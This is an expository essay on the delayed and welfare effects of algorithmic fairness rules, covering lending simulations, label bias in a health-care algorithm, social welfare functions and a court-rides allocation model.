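A loan can hurt the person who gets it, so a higher approval rate is not always good for a group. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study this with a one-step model. A bank approves or refuses each applicant, borrowers repay or default, and their credit scores change. In the version the researchers simulate, repaying adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 150. Refused applicants keep the score they had. A borrower who repays with probability ρ can expect a change of

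Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ),

which is positive only when ρ is above two-thirds. The bank has a different break-even point. If a default costs it four times what it earns on a repaid loan, it makes money only when ρ is above four-fifths. An applicant with a 70% chance of repaying would therefore gain, on average, from a loan that loses the bank money. When the chance is below two-thirds, both sides can expect to lose.

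Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 applicants. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, twenty have a 70% chance and sixty have a 50% chance. On average, a loan raises the scores of the first twenty by 52.5 points and the next twenty by 7.5, but lowers the scores of the other sixty by 37.5. The bank approves the safest applicants first.

| Loans approved | Average change in the group's score | Bank's profit (in units of one repaid loan) |
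|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 | +10 |
| 40 | +12.0 | 0 |
| 60 | +4.5 | −30 |
| 80 | −3.0 | −60 |

A bank that only wants profit approves 20 applicants from a group. The group's average score would rise most with 40 loans, and after 72 loans it would be lower than at the start.

Where the bank ends up in this table under a rule of equal approval rates depends on the other group. Suppose that 80% of the advantaged group's applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. If that group is nine times as large as the disadvantaged group, the bank does best by approving 80% of both, because turning away good customers in the large group would cost more than making bad loans in the small one. The disadvantaged group's average score then falls by 3 points instead of rising by 10.5. If the advantaged group is only twice as large, with everything else unchanged, the bank does best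 by approving 40% of both, and the disadvantaged group's average score rises by 12 points instead of 10.5.

Liu and colleagues prove general versions of these results. They say that a policy does *active harm* to a group if it lowers the group's average score, and *relative harm* if it leaves the average lower than profit maximisation would. Equal approval rates can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. So can equal *true positive rates*, which require the bank to approve the same share of the people who would repay in each group. Profit maximisation never does active harm if every loan that is profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score.

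Requiring equal true positive rates can even reduce lending to a disadvantaged group, which requiring equal approval rates never does in this model. This can happen when the group is sharply divided between very safe and very risky applicants. Most of those who would repay are then safe applicants whom the bank already approves, so the group can have a higher true positive rate than the other group despite its lower approval rate. Equalising the groups' true positive rates then means approving fewer applicants from the disadvantaged group.

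The researchers also ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and White borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered the average score of the Black group. Profit maximisation and equal true positive rates both raised it, by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the three policies lowered the average. The bank then makes money only on applicants with at least a 91% chance of repaying, so it rejects many people who would gain from a loan, which leaves more room for a fairness rule to help.

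The scores and repayment rates in this simulation are real, but the researchers chose the figures of +75 and −150. The repayment data record whether people fell 90 days behind on any account, not what would happen to people who got an extra loan because of a fairness rule. A credit score is also a rough measure of welfare, since someone might default on a loan that paid for urgent surgery and still be glad they took it. The study shows how equal approval rates can backfire, but not that they have done so for actual borrowers.

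Liu and colleagues also find that a fairness rule that increases lending to a disadvantaged group is more likely to help if the bank systematically underestimates the group's scores and so lends it too little. But when good estimates of how lending affects scores are available, they suggest using those estimates directly to choose the lending rate that raises the group's average score the most, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example above, a bank willing to give up 10 units of profit would make 40 loans.

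### Effects beyond the first decision

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) extend the model of Liu and colleagues so that borrowers who repay may apply for a second loan. They judge each lending policy by the population it produces, and their results are more favourable to fairness. Accepting an applicant just below the bank's break-even point costs the bank almost nothing, and an applicant who repays returns as a safer customer.

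In one simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues varied how much weight a lender gave to reducing the rejection rate of the worse-off group. A default cost the lender five times its profit on a repaid loan. Judged by the lender's losses and the group's rejection rate, every policy with a small weight was Pareto dominated by one with a larger weight. Among the policies that were not dominated, the one with the smallest weight lowered the cut-off for Black applicants from a score of about 655 to about 580 and left the cut-off for White applicants unchanged.

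The result changed when the aim was to close the gap in rejection rates. The lender narrowed the gap partly by refusing more White applicants, raising their cut-off from about 600 to as much as 700. White applicants were the large majority, so the lost business outweighed the gains from lending to more Black applicants, and the lender did best by giving fairness no weight.

Valdrighi and colleagues also show that a performance statistic can improve because people are doing worse. In an extreme version of the model, repaying did not raise a borrower's score, and defaulting still lowered it by 150 points. Lending to more high-risk Black applicants reduced the group's average chance of repaying, but the lender's accuracy improved because the people who had defaulted were now easy to reject correctly. False negative rates can mislead similarly. If a refusal damages people's prospects more than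 a default would, a lender can reduce the number of creditworthy people it refuses by refusing more people in the first round, because fewer of them will still be creditworthy in the second.

Over many rounds, the results depend on how people respond to being accepted. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) presents a model in which each decision changes the chance that a person will be qualified next time. Acceptance can give people resources that help them become or stay qualified (the "leg-up" effect), but it can also make them feel less need to try (the "lack of motivation" effect). Lowering a group's threshold raises the share of its members who are qualified in the next round if the leg-up effect is stronger, and reduces it if the other effect is stronger. The paper concludes that the same fairness rule can narrow or widen the gap between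 groups.

Other simulations differ in the same way. In *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), equal approval rates hurt the advantaged group at first but eventually left both groups better off, and equal true positive rates also improved both. *FairSense* (2025) describes another lending model in which equal true positive rates may lead to long-term unfairness. It also warns that such simulations are only as valid as their model of the environment.

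A gap that has closed may open again. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models two groups with equal advantages and finds that they repeatedly drift apart by chance alone and then converge again. If one group has even a very small advantage from its social network, the separation can become permanent. An auditor who measures parity only once could therefore do so when the groups are unusually equal or unequal.

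Reducing inequality between groups can also make the treatment of individuals less fair. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports a simulation of a public employment service that used a model to decide which jobseekers would get targeted help. A biased model reduced inequality between two protected groups by the end of the simulation, but it violated the standard that similar individuals should get similar treatment.

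These simulations show that before choosing a rule, a real bank or employment service would have to find out how acceptance and refusal change people's later prospects and whether those effects differ between groups. None of the simulations is enough to determine which rule it should adopt.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

The lending models assume that the bank knows each applicant's true chance of repaying. Real algorithms learn from a recorded outcome, called the *label*, which may differ from the outcome that matters. A systematic difference between the two is called *label bias*. An algorithm with label bias can predict its label accurately for every group and still direct help to the wrong people.

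The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of the algorithm's scores for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

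The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, for example, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. An auditor who compared scores with costs would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' health instead. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in annual costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated their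 need. The researchers suggest several possible causes of the lower spending, including barriers to care that come with poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

The study's most quoted figure, that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The result is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would do, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which an algorithm has to predict. The simulation also only replaced White patients with Black patients, so sick White patients below the cut-off stayed out.

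In a more realistic test, the researchers trained new models, again without race, on three different labels: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
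|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. It also made the model better at finding sick patients and worse at finding expensive ones, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money might still have preferred the original model.

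Doctors' judgement did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random and 29.2% if the same number had been chosen by predicted illness. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers to replace the cost label with an index combining cost and health, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients over White patients with the same scores fell by 84%.

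This case supports the consequentialist critique in one respect. The algorithm did not use race and was calibrated for the label it predicted, yet it gave less help to Black patients than to equally sick White patients. But the Black share of the programme is also a statistic about decisions, and the study did not measure whether the patients added by a better label would become healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues say that health systems assume the neediest patients will benefit most, and that finding out who does is a harder, causal problem.

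Diabetes screening could go wrong in the same way if a clinic built its model from doctors' diagnoses instead of blood tests. Suppose patients in two groups have a true risk of 2%, but doctors have diagnosed 90% of the cases in one group and 60% in the other. A model trained on diagnoses would estimate risks of 1.8% and 1.2%. With a threshold of 1.5%, the clinic would screen only the first group, even though patients in the second are just as likely to have diabetes and those who have it are less likely to know. The model would still look perfectly calibrated if the clinic checked it against diagnoses.

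### What happens to the people who are refused

Consequentialists also have a measurement problem. To compare policies by their effects, they need to know Y¹ − Y⁰, the difference between a person's outcomes with and without treatment, for the people whose treatment would change. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. A bank can follow the borrowers it approves, but it cannot see how they would have lived without the loan. It never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, let alone whether the loan would have improved their lives.

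The lending models show how much depends on this. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves an applicant's credit score unchanged. They acknowledge that it may lower the score in reality, but say that the effect is small compared with that of a default. The main simulations of Valdrighi and colleagues instead assume that a refused applicant loses 50 points. An applicant is then better off with a loan when

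75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) > −50,

which is true for any ρ above 44%, instead of 67%.

This reverses the earlier example's conclusion about equal approval rates. Applicants with a 50% chance of repaying lose 37.5 points on average if the bank approves them, but 50 if it refuses. The group's average score falls by 13 points with 80 loans and by 29.5 with 20. The parity rule now protects the group it previously harmed, because of the 50-point loss from refusal, which neither study measured. Liu and colleagues are probably right about the direct effect on credit scores. But refusal could have a much larger effect on a person's life, for example if someone who cannot borrow to repair a car loses their job.

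Researchers can fill the gap by assuming that refused applicants would have done as well as approved applicants with the same recorded features. This assumption fails if the decision-maker knew something that isn't in the data. For example, a loan officer might approve only the low-scoring applicants who interview well, and those applicants may repay more often than the ones the officer refused would have. A researcher who saw only the scores would then overestimate how well the refused applicants would have done.

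Randomised experiments solve the problem most directly. A bank could take applicants with a 50% to 80% chance of repaying, approve half of them at random, and compare the two halves' debts, incomes and credit scores several years later. Because chance alone decided who got a loan, any systematic difference between the halves is an effect of the loan.

The same data can also be used to evaluate policies that the bank has never tried, as *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* explains. Let T be the decision that each applicant received at random and d(X) the decision that a new policy would have made. With a 50:50 experiment, the average outcome among applicants for whom T = d(X) estimates the average outcome under the new policy. When the odds vary between applicants, each matching applicant counts in inverse proportion to the probability of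 the decision they received:

average welfare under d = E[ 1{T = d(X)} · Y / P(T | X) ].

A bank could use one experiment to compare a single threshold, equal approval rates and many other rules by their effects on borrowers.

Experiments of this kind are common in advertising but much harder to justify in court or in medicine. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of deciding bail by a coin toss. For high-stakes decisions, *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* suggests switching at random between two algorithms that experts have already vetted. Every defendant then gets a decision from a system that someone is willing to defend. But researchers learn only about people on whom the algorithms disagree. If both would detain a defendant, the experiment gives no evidence about what would have happened if the defendant had been released.

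Existing rules sometimes create something close to an experiment. Patients just above and just below the 97th percentile in the care management programme are likely to be very similar, but only those above it are automatically identified for enrolment. Comparing the two groups' later health, a method called *regression discontinuity*, would estimate the programme's effect on patients near that cut-off. It would reveal little about the effect on patients at the 80th percentile, which the hospital would need to know if it were considering a much lower threshold. Similarly, if a court assigns cases to judges at random and some judges release more defendants than others, researchers can compare what later happens to the defendants of lenient and strict judges. This works only if the judges affect defendants' lives through the release decision alone.

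Once an organisation has measured such effects, it can use the measurements to train its algorithm. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a method for training a model to be as accurate as possible while keeping its delayed effects within chosen limits. The training data must include a measure of what happened to each person after an earlier model's decision. For a loan or a college place, collecting this data can take years, and the economy may change in the meantime.

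Even a good experiment may not predict what happens when a policy applies to everyone. Kasy's equation and most experiments rely on the assumption that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else's outcome. Lending to a few hundred extra applicants will not change house prices in their city, but a law that makes every bank lend to more applicants might.

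## Whose welfare counts, and how is a policy chosen by it?

A decision-maker who knew exactly how each policy would affect each person would still have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. A *social welfare function* does this by combining everyone's welfare under each policy into one number. The decision-maker then chooses the policy with the highest number.

### Four policies for two groups

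Suppose a city can choose among four policies that affect two groups of equal size, and everyone in a group ends up with the same welfare. The first column of the table gives each group's welfare.

| Policy | Sum | Sum of square roots | Welfare of the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 1) | 17 | 5.00 | 1 |
| (9, 5) | 14 | 5.24 | 5 |
| (6, 6) | 12 | 4.90 | 6 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 4.00 | 4 |

A *utilitarian* function adds up welfare, which puts (16, 1) first. A *prioritarian* function also counts every gain, but gives it more weight when it goes to someone who is worse off. For example, if the function adds up the square roots of each person's welfare, raising one person from 1 to 4 adds as much to the total as raising another from 9 to 16, and (9, 5) comes first. A *maximin* function depends only on the welfare of the worst-off person, which puts (6, 6) first.

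No function that rises when everyone's welfare rises can rank (4, 4) first, because both groups do better under (6, 6). But someone who looked only at the gap between the groups would rank (4, 4) level with (6, 6), because neither has a gap, and above (9, 5), even though both groups have more under (9, 5).

Adding up square roots is the α = 1/2 case of adding up u^α, where u is a person's welfare and α is between 0 and 1. Smaller values of α give more priority to the worse-off. The family extends to α = 0 with the sum of logarithms, which ranks policies by the product of people's welfare (*Nash welfare*), and to negative α with the sum of −u^α. It approaches maximin as α falls without limit. In the example, (9, 5) is the best policy for every α between about −2.9 and 0.63, so people can disagree a lot about how much priority the worse-off deserve and still choose the same policy.

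Each function has implications that some people find hard to accept. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that if we add up welfare, a world where half the people have a welfare of 1 and half have 0 is as good as one where everyone has 0.5. Nash welfare and maximin avoid this, but both fall to 0 if a single person has a welfare of 0, however well everyone else is doing. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also describes a *sufficientarian* standard, which requires every group's expected welfare to be above some threshold. With a threshold of 3, only (16, 1) fails, so the city would need another principle to rule out (4, 4).

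The family also assumes that multiplying everyone's welfare by the same number never changes the ranking. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), a paper on triage and similar dilemmas, drops that assumption, so a planner can accept unequal shares when the stakes are small and insist on equal shares when they are large, or the reverse.

Suppose the city randomised its policy by tossing a coin to decide which group got 16 and which got 1. Each group could expect 8.5, which is better than (6, 6), but one would end up with 1. A maximin planner would toss the coin if they applied the function to expected welfare, but not if they applied it to what actually happens. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a paper on generative AI tools, takes the second approach.

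### Comparing different people's welfare

The sum only makes sense if a unit of welfare means the same thing in both groups. Suppose the city has underestimated group 2's welfare by half. The true figures are then (16, 2), (9, 10), (6, 12) and (4, 8), and a utilitarian should choose the second policy instead of the first.

A utilitarian who thought the original figures were right, but counted group 2's welfare twice, would also choose the second policy. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, define social welfare as the average of w(x) · u, where u is a person's welfare and w(x) is a weight that a planner chooses for people with features x. Setting every weight to 1 is also a choice. Because measurement errors and different weights have the same effect on the sum, officials could present a judgement about whose welfare matters more as a technical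 decision about measurement.

It is also unclear what to measure. Kasy lists several options: people's legal rights, their resources (such as income, education and health), their opportunities, and how well their lives go by their own preferences. The choice of measure can determine how policies rank. If the figures in the table were incomes, and welfare were the square root of income, a utilitarian would choose (9, 5) without giving special priority to the worse-off.

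Economists often measure a benefit by the amount of money that would be just as good for the person who gets it. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, show how to use this measure to evaluate algorithms. The measure puts everyone's gains in dollars, but a rich person might value a taxi ride at $50 and a poor person at $10 even if the poor person needs it more. Kasy and Abebe therefore multiply each amount by a welfare weight, which brings back the problem of choosing weights. Another option is to ask people how much they need something, but Rosenfeld and Xu warn that people will exaggerate if doing so gets them better treatment.

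Someone must also decide whom to include. Kasy asks whether the sum should cover only citizens or residents, or also include people elsewhere, future generations and animals. Even in a narrow decision such as whether to grant bail, including the victims of crime can reverse the ranking of two policies.

### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

One argument for giving priority to the worse-off asks us to choose a policy without knowing which person we will be. Philosophers call this choosing from behind a *veil of ignorance*. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, express the value of a policy to such a chooser as

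Σ p_i φ(u_i),

where p_i is the chance of being person i and u_i is that person's welfare. If φ is a straight line, the chooser is indifferent to risk and maximises average welfare. The economist John Harsanyi defended utilitarianism this way. If φ flattens out as welfare rises, like the square root, the chooser dislikes the risk of turning out to be badly off. For instance, they prefer (2, 2) to (1, 3). With unlimited aversion to risk, the formula becomes maximin, which is closer to Rawls's view.

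This explains how a self-interested person could prefer equality, but it bases the amount of priority given to the worse-off on the chooser's attitude to risk. A critic could reply that what we owe the worse-off does not depend on how cautious we are.

In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues apply the idea to machine learning. They imagine four models that give different benefits, such as salaries, to five people.

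| Model | Benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 4 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 4 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 5 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 5 |

Four of the five people do better under D than under A, and the fifth loses only 0.02. Someone who cared only about equality would still prefer A. Heidari and colleagues recommend functions from the family above with α between 0 and 1, which rank C above D, D above A, and A above B. Maximin ranks A above D because of the fifth person's loss.

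They derive the family from a few conditions. Social welfare must rise if everyone becomes better off, and it must not depend on who has which benefit. People unaffected by a choice must not influence it, and multiplying all the benefits by the same number must not change the ranking. When α is between 0 and 1, social welfare also rises whenever a better-off person gives some benefit to a worse-off person, unless the transfer reverses their order and widens the gap between them. Measures of inequality usually share this last property, but they do not satisfy the first condition, which rules out choosing (4, 4).

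When Heidari and colleagues test their proposal, however, they measure a person's "benefit" by comparing the prediction with the one the person deserved, not by how the person's life goes. In the COMPAS data, the benefit is 1 for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrongly unfavourable one and 1.5 for a wrongly favourable one. By this measure alone, the best policy is to give everyone the favourable prediction. The researchers therefore make the model as accurate as possible while keeping average utility above a chosen minimum. As they raise the minimum, gaps in error rates between racial groups shrink because more defendants get the favourable prediction. The welfare measure covers only the defendants. Potential victims affect the result only through the accuracy requirement, which wasn't designed to measure their welfare.

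### Why equalized odds can lower everyone's welfare

Liang and Lu ask whether someone behind the veil would ever choose a parity rule. In their main example, a treatment helps people who need it and harms people who don't. Suppose that 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 need it, the groups are the same size, and the algorithm's only input is each patient's group. A patient's welfare is 1 if the decision is right for them and 0 otherwise.

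A designer who maximises social welfare treats everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2. Average welfare is then 0.8 in each group, the highest possible for both, so utilitarian, prioritarian and maximin designers all make this choice.

Since the algorithm cannot tell who needs treatment, it can satisfy equalized odds only by treating both groups at a single rate, q. Average welfare is then

- 0.2 + 0.6q in group 1
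- 0.8 − 0.6q in group 2.

If the algorithm treats everyone, group 2 falls to 0.2. If it treats half of each group at random, both fall to 0.5. The average across the two groups is always 0.5, so the algorithm makes the wrong decision half the time. Allowing a small gap in treatment rates does not reconcile the two designers, because the best policy treats 100% of one group and 0% of the other.

Liang and Lu prove a more general result about two designers. One maximises social welfare, and the other maximises accuracy under equalized odds, equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates or equal decision rates. For any such pair, there is some population for which they choose differently.

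The result does not show how often this happens. If 80% of both groups needed treatment, the welfare designer would treat everyone, which would satisfy equalized odds too. If the algorithm could identify exactly who needed treatment, it could treat only those people, which would also satisfy both designers. The proof covers only decisions that are better for some people and worse for others, so it does not apply to a promotion that every employee wants. The proof does show that the veil of ignorance cannot be used to justify parity rules in every population.

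### Do fairness rules serve the decision-maker?

Kasy's objection that fairness definitions encode the decision-maker's interests goes back to his work with Abebe. They argue that these definitions treat the decision-maker's goal as the standard of what people deserve. For example, if an employer wants productive workers, a fairness rule called *predictive parity* requires the people hired from each group to be equally productive on average. The rule doesn't account for why one group has fewer productive applicants or how rejection affects applicants.

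Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups, of whom 80 in the first and 60 in the second would be productive. The employer can't tell which applicants these are, but hiring from either group is profitable on average, so it hires all 200. This violates predictive parity because 80% of the hires from the first group are productive and only 60% from the second. The employer then buys a perfect test and hires only the 140 productive applicants. Every hire is now productive, so predictive parity is satisfied. But 60 people who would have been hired without the test are rejected, 40 of them from the second group, which already had fewer productive applicants.

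Kasy and Abebe use an example like this to show that a decision can become fairer by this definition while welfare falls and inequality rises. The example leaves out anyone who gains from the company's higher productivity, such as customers, so it does not show that the test is bad for society overall.

They find a similar pattern in the COMPAS data. The table compares the actual scores with two hypothetical alternatives. In one, the court lowers every Black defendant's score by one point and raises every White defendant's by one. In the other, the tool predicts reoffending perfectly.

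| Scenario | Share of higher-risk defendants who reoffend (Black, White) | Average days in jail (Black, White) | Spread of days in jail, all defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores adjusted by race | 67%, 55% | 49, 37 | 24 |
| Actual scores | 64%, 60% | 53, 29 | 25 |
| Perfect prediction | 100%, 100% | 66, 43 | 60 |

"Higher-risk" here means a score above 4 out of 10, and the spread is the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Predictive parity improves at each step down the table. The racial gap in jail time rises from 12 days to about 23 at the first step but does not grow at the second. Kasy and Abebe, however, describe inequality between the races as rising throughout. Inequality among all defendants more than doubles at the second step.

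These figures rely on the assumption, which Kasy and Abebe call strong, that among defendants with the same recorded features, differences in score are unrelated to anything else that affects jail time. They also measure only days in jail. A tool that predicted perfectly could prevent many crimes, and a social welfare function that included the victims might rank it first.

Kasy and Abebe want researchers to ask who chose an algorithm's goal, as well as how it treats people. They propose working backwards from a policy to the weights that would justify it. Suppose a utilitarian official in the four-policy example counts each unit of group 2's welfare w times. Then (16, 1) is best if w is below 1.75, (9, 5) if it is between 1.75 and 3, and (6, 6) if it is above 3. An official who chooses (16, 1) is acting as if w were below 1.75, even if they have never thought about weights. Kasy and Abebe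 treat the implied weights as one measure of a group's power. However, an official might make the same choice because they care little about group 2 or because they have misjudged how the policies would affect it, and the calculation can't show which.

Training a model to be as accurate as possible also implicitly weights people's welfare. Rosenfeld and Xu show that it amounts to maximising a social welfare function in which everyone gains 1 from a correct prediction and everyone counts equally. A correct diagnosis then counts the same for a cancer patient as for a healthy person.

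Kasy's 2024 review restates the charge more strongly, saying that profit maximisation implies fairness. He proves that if a company's profits are close to what it would earn by knowing every applicant's true productivity, its decisions nearly satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. Such a company makes very few mistakes, so its error rates are close to zero in every group and therefore similar across groups.

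However, the proof compares the company with one that has perfect knowledge, and a real company can fall far short of that even when it makes the best possible use of its data. In Broward County, even the safest policy had a false positive rate more than twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. When predictions are that imperfect, maximising the decision-maker's goal does not produce equal error rates, and requiring equal rates means achieving less of that goal. Kasy is more persuasive when he says that these rules accept the decision-maker's definition of merit than when he suggests that they never conflict with its profits.

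Kasy exempts demographic parity from the charge because it requires equal hiring rates without referring to merit. But equal hiring rates do not equalise welfare. If one group starts out worse off and a job is worth the same to everyone, equalising average welfare requires hiring from that group at a higher rate. Similarly, a university might reduce inequality by admitting students with lower predicted grades from an underrepresented group, but an auditor who compared applicants only by predicted grades would call its algorithm biased.

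### Free rides to court

*Learning to be Fair* describes a way to turn people's views about such trade-offs into a policy. Its example is an imaginary programme that offers free rides to court to clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. When a client misses a court date, the judge often issues a *bench warrant*, which allows the police to arrest them and can lead to weeks or months in jail. *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (2023), a study of the same office, reports that 10–15% of its clients' court dates end in a bench warrant. Nearly a third of clients received at least one in 2022.

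The researchers used the office's records to estimate each client's chance of appearing in court without a ride. They assumed that everyone who got a ride would appear, and that rides cost $5 a mile in each direction. To get the most appearances from a fixed budget, the office should rank clients by

(chance of appearing with a ride − chance without one) / cost of the ride.

Suppose two clients each have a 60% chance of appearing in court without help. One lives two miles from the courthouse and the other eight, so their round trips cost $20 and $80. The office can give rides to four clients like the first for the price of one like the second.

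Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse than White clients. If the office used this ranking with a budget of $50,000 a year, it would spend an average of $6.86 on each White client and $4.54 on each Vietnamese client. It could equalise spending, but it would then pay for fewer rides, and more people would miss court.

To find out how people would make this trade-off, the researchers surveyed 297 Americans about an imaginary county with 5,000 Black and 5,000 White clients, where the Black clients lived farther from court on average. Respondents chose from five ways of dividing $50,000 between the two groups, each with the most court appearances possible for that division. Most were willing to give up some appearances to spend more on Black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted to spend roughly equal amounts on the two groups, but respondents within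 each party disagreed widely.

The researchers take this disagreement as evidence against fixed fairness rules, which might not reflect what stakeholders want. But the average answer was close to spending parity, one of the rules they criticise. Their better argument is that people's views should depend on how many appearances they would have to give up. Someone who would give up 20 for equal spending might not give up 200. The survey covered only one county and one set of trade-offs, so it did not test this.

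These respondents also may not be the right stakeholders. The researchers recruited them online to resemble American adults in sex, age and ethnicity. Public defender clients, who would go to jail if they missed court, might care more about the number of appearances. Santa Clara taxpayers, judges and victims might have other priorities. The researchers also decided which options to offer. Respondents could not choose to discourage judges from issuing bench warrants, which the researchers acknowledge might reduce jail time more simply and effectively than rides.

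Even a perfect survey would only show what people prefer, which may not be what is right. In a county where the majority cared little about a minority, a survey could produce weights that ignored the minority's welfare. Officials still have to make the trade-off somehow, and asking the public is more open than leaving it to whoever writes the software. This defence appeals to a fair procedure for choosing the weights, so consequentialists who use it cannot dismiss procedural values altogether.

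### Putting a price on unequal spending

The researchers express a policymaker's preferences as a formula. The utility of a policy is

U = E[r] − Σ λ_g · |S_g − S|,

where r is the value of what happens to a client, S_g is average spending on clients in group g, and S is average spending on all clients. The first term rewards good results. The second subtracts a penalty for each group whose spending differs from the average, and λ_g determines its size.

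In the simplest version, r is 1 if the client appears in court and 0 otherwise. The paper also gives a more detailed version,

r = (a + c₁y)(1 + c₂f),

where a is 1 for a client who gets a ride, y is 1 for one who appears, and f is 1 for one who often encounters the police. A ride then has some value even if the client misses court. Both rides and appearances matter more for people whom the police often stop, because an open warrant is more likely to put them in jail. Somebody still has to choose c₁ and c₂, which involves the same comparisons between people as any other welfare weights.

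The penalty sets how many appearances a policymaker would give up to make spending more equal. Suppose the office has two groups of 5,000 clients. One policy gains 900 appearances and spends $7 per person on one group and $3 on the other. Another gains 840 and spends $5 per person on each. If λ is 0.0015 for both groups, the policies are equally good, because the penalty for the $4 gap is 0.0015 × 4 × 10,000 = 60 appearances. A policymaker with a higher λ prefers the policy with equal spending.

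With a large enough λ, this approach would have the same result as a parity rule. Liang and Lu show that a fairness constraint is equivalent to an infinite penalty for violating it. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers reply that λ should follow from people's preferences over outcomes instead of determining them. Officials would look at the results of several policies, say which they prefer, and then find the λ that fits those preferences. They might choose equal spending in one programme but not in another, whereas a parity rule would require it in both.

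That difference is real, but the penalty still applies to spending, not welfare. Equal spending across groups does not make a client who misses court any better off. If unequal spending makes Vietnamese residents trust the courts less, a consequentialist can count that as a harm, but should then estimate the harm itself. Policymakers who value equal spending for its own sake are counting something besides welfare.

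A large penalty can also favour levelling down. Suppose the city in the four-policy example adds up welfare and subtracts λ times the gap between the groups. Then (9, 5) scores 14 − 4λ and (4, 4) scores 8. If λ is above 1.5, the city prefers (4, 4), even though it leaves both groups worse off. Prioritarian functions never do this, because a gain to anyone always raises the total. The danger is smaller in the rides programme, where money taken from one group can pay for rides in the other.

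### Finding the best policy by linear programming

With two groups and one kind of help, the office can try every division of the budget between them and give each group's share to its members who gain most per dollar. This becomes impractical with many overlapping groups and several kinds of help, so the researchers use *linear programming*, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum within fixed limits.

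1. Sort clients into types, such as 25-year-olds who live five miles away and have missed court once. For each type, the computer chooses the probability of offering each kind of help.
2. The expected benefit and the total cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so the method can maximise one while limiting the other.
3. The absolute value in the penalty is not a weighted sum. The researchers replace it with a new variable, w_g, and require the difference S_g − S to lie between −w_g and w_g.
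4. Because the formula subtracts λ_g · w_g, the computer makes w_g as small as it can, which is exactly the size of the difference.

With 1,000 types of client, 10 groups and five kinds of help, this takes a second or two on an ordinary computer.

The method works only for some moral views. A penalty based on the absolute value treats each extra dollar of inequality as equally bad. Someone who thinks large gaps are disproportionately worse would need a squared penalty, which takes more computing. The earlier version of *Learning to be Fair* also proves that if policymakers could specify any utility function, finding the best policy would be *NP-hard*, which means no known method is fast in every case.

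### Learning by trial

To solve the linear program, the office needs to know how much a ride would help each type of client, but a new programme has no record of this. The office could run an experiment that assigns rides at random, then use the results to choose a policy. During the experiment, however, it would spend much of its money on people who didn't need help.

The researchers instead propose a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that adjusts its decisions as results come in. After each client, it updates its estimates of how well each kind of help works for each type of person and solves the linear program again. If it always used its best estimates, it might stop trying an option too early because that option had failed a few times by chance. One version, *upper confidence bound*, therefore uses optimistic estimates, which are high for options with little evidence, so the algorithm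 tries those options and learns more. Another version, *Thompson sampling*, draws its estimates at random from the range the evidence supports.

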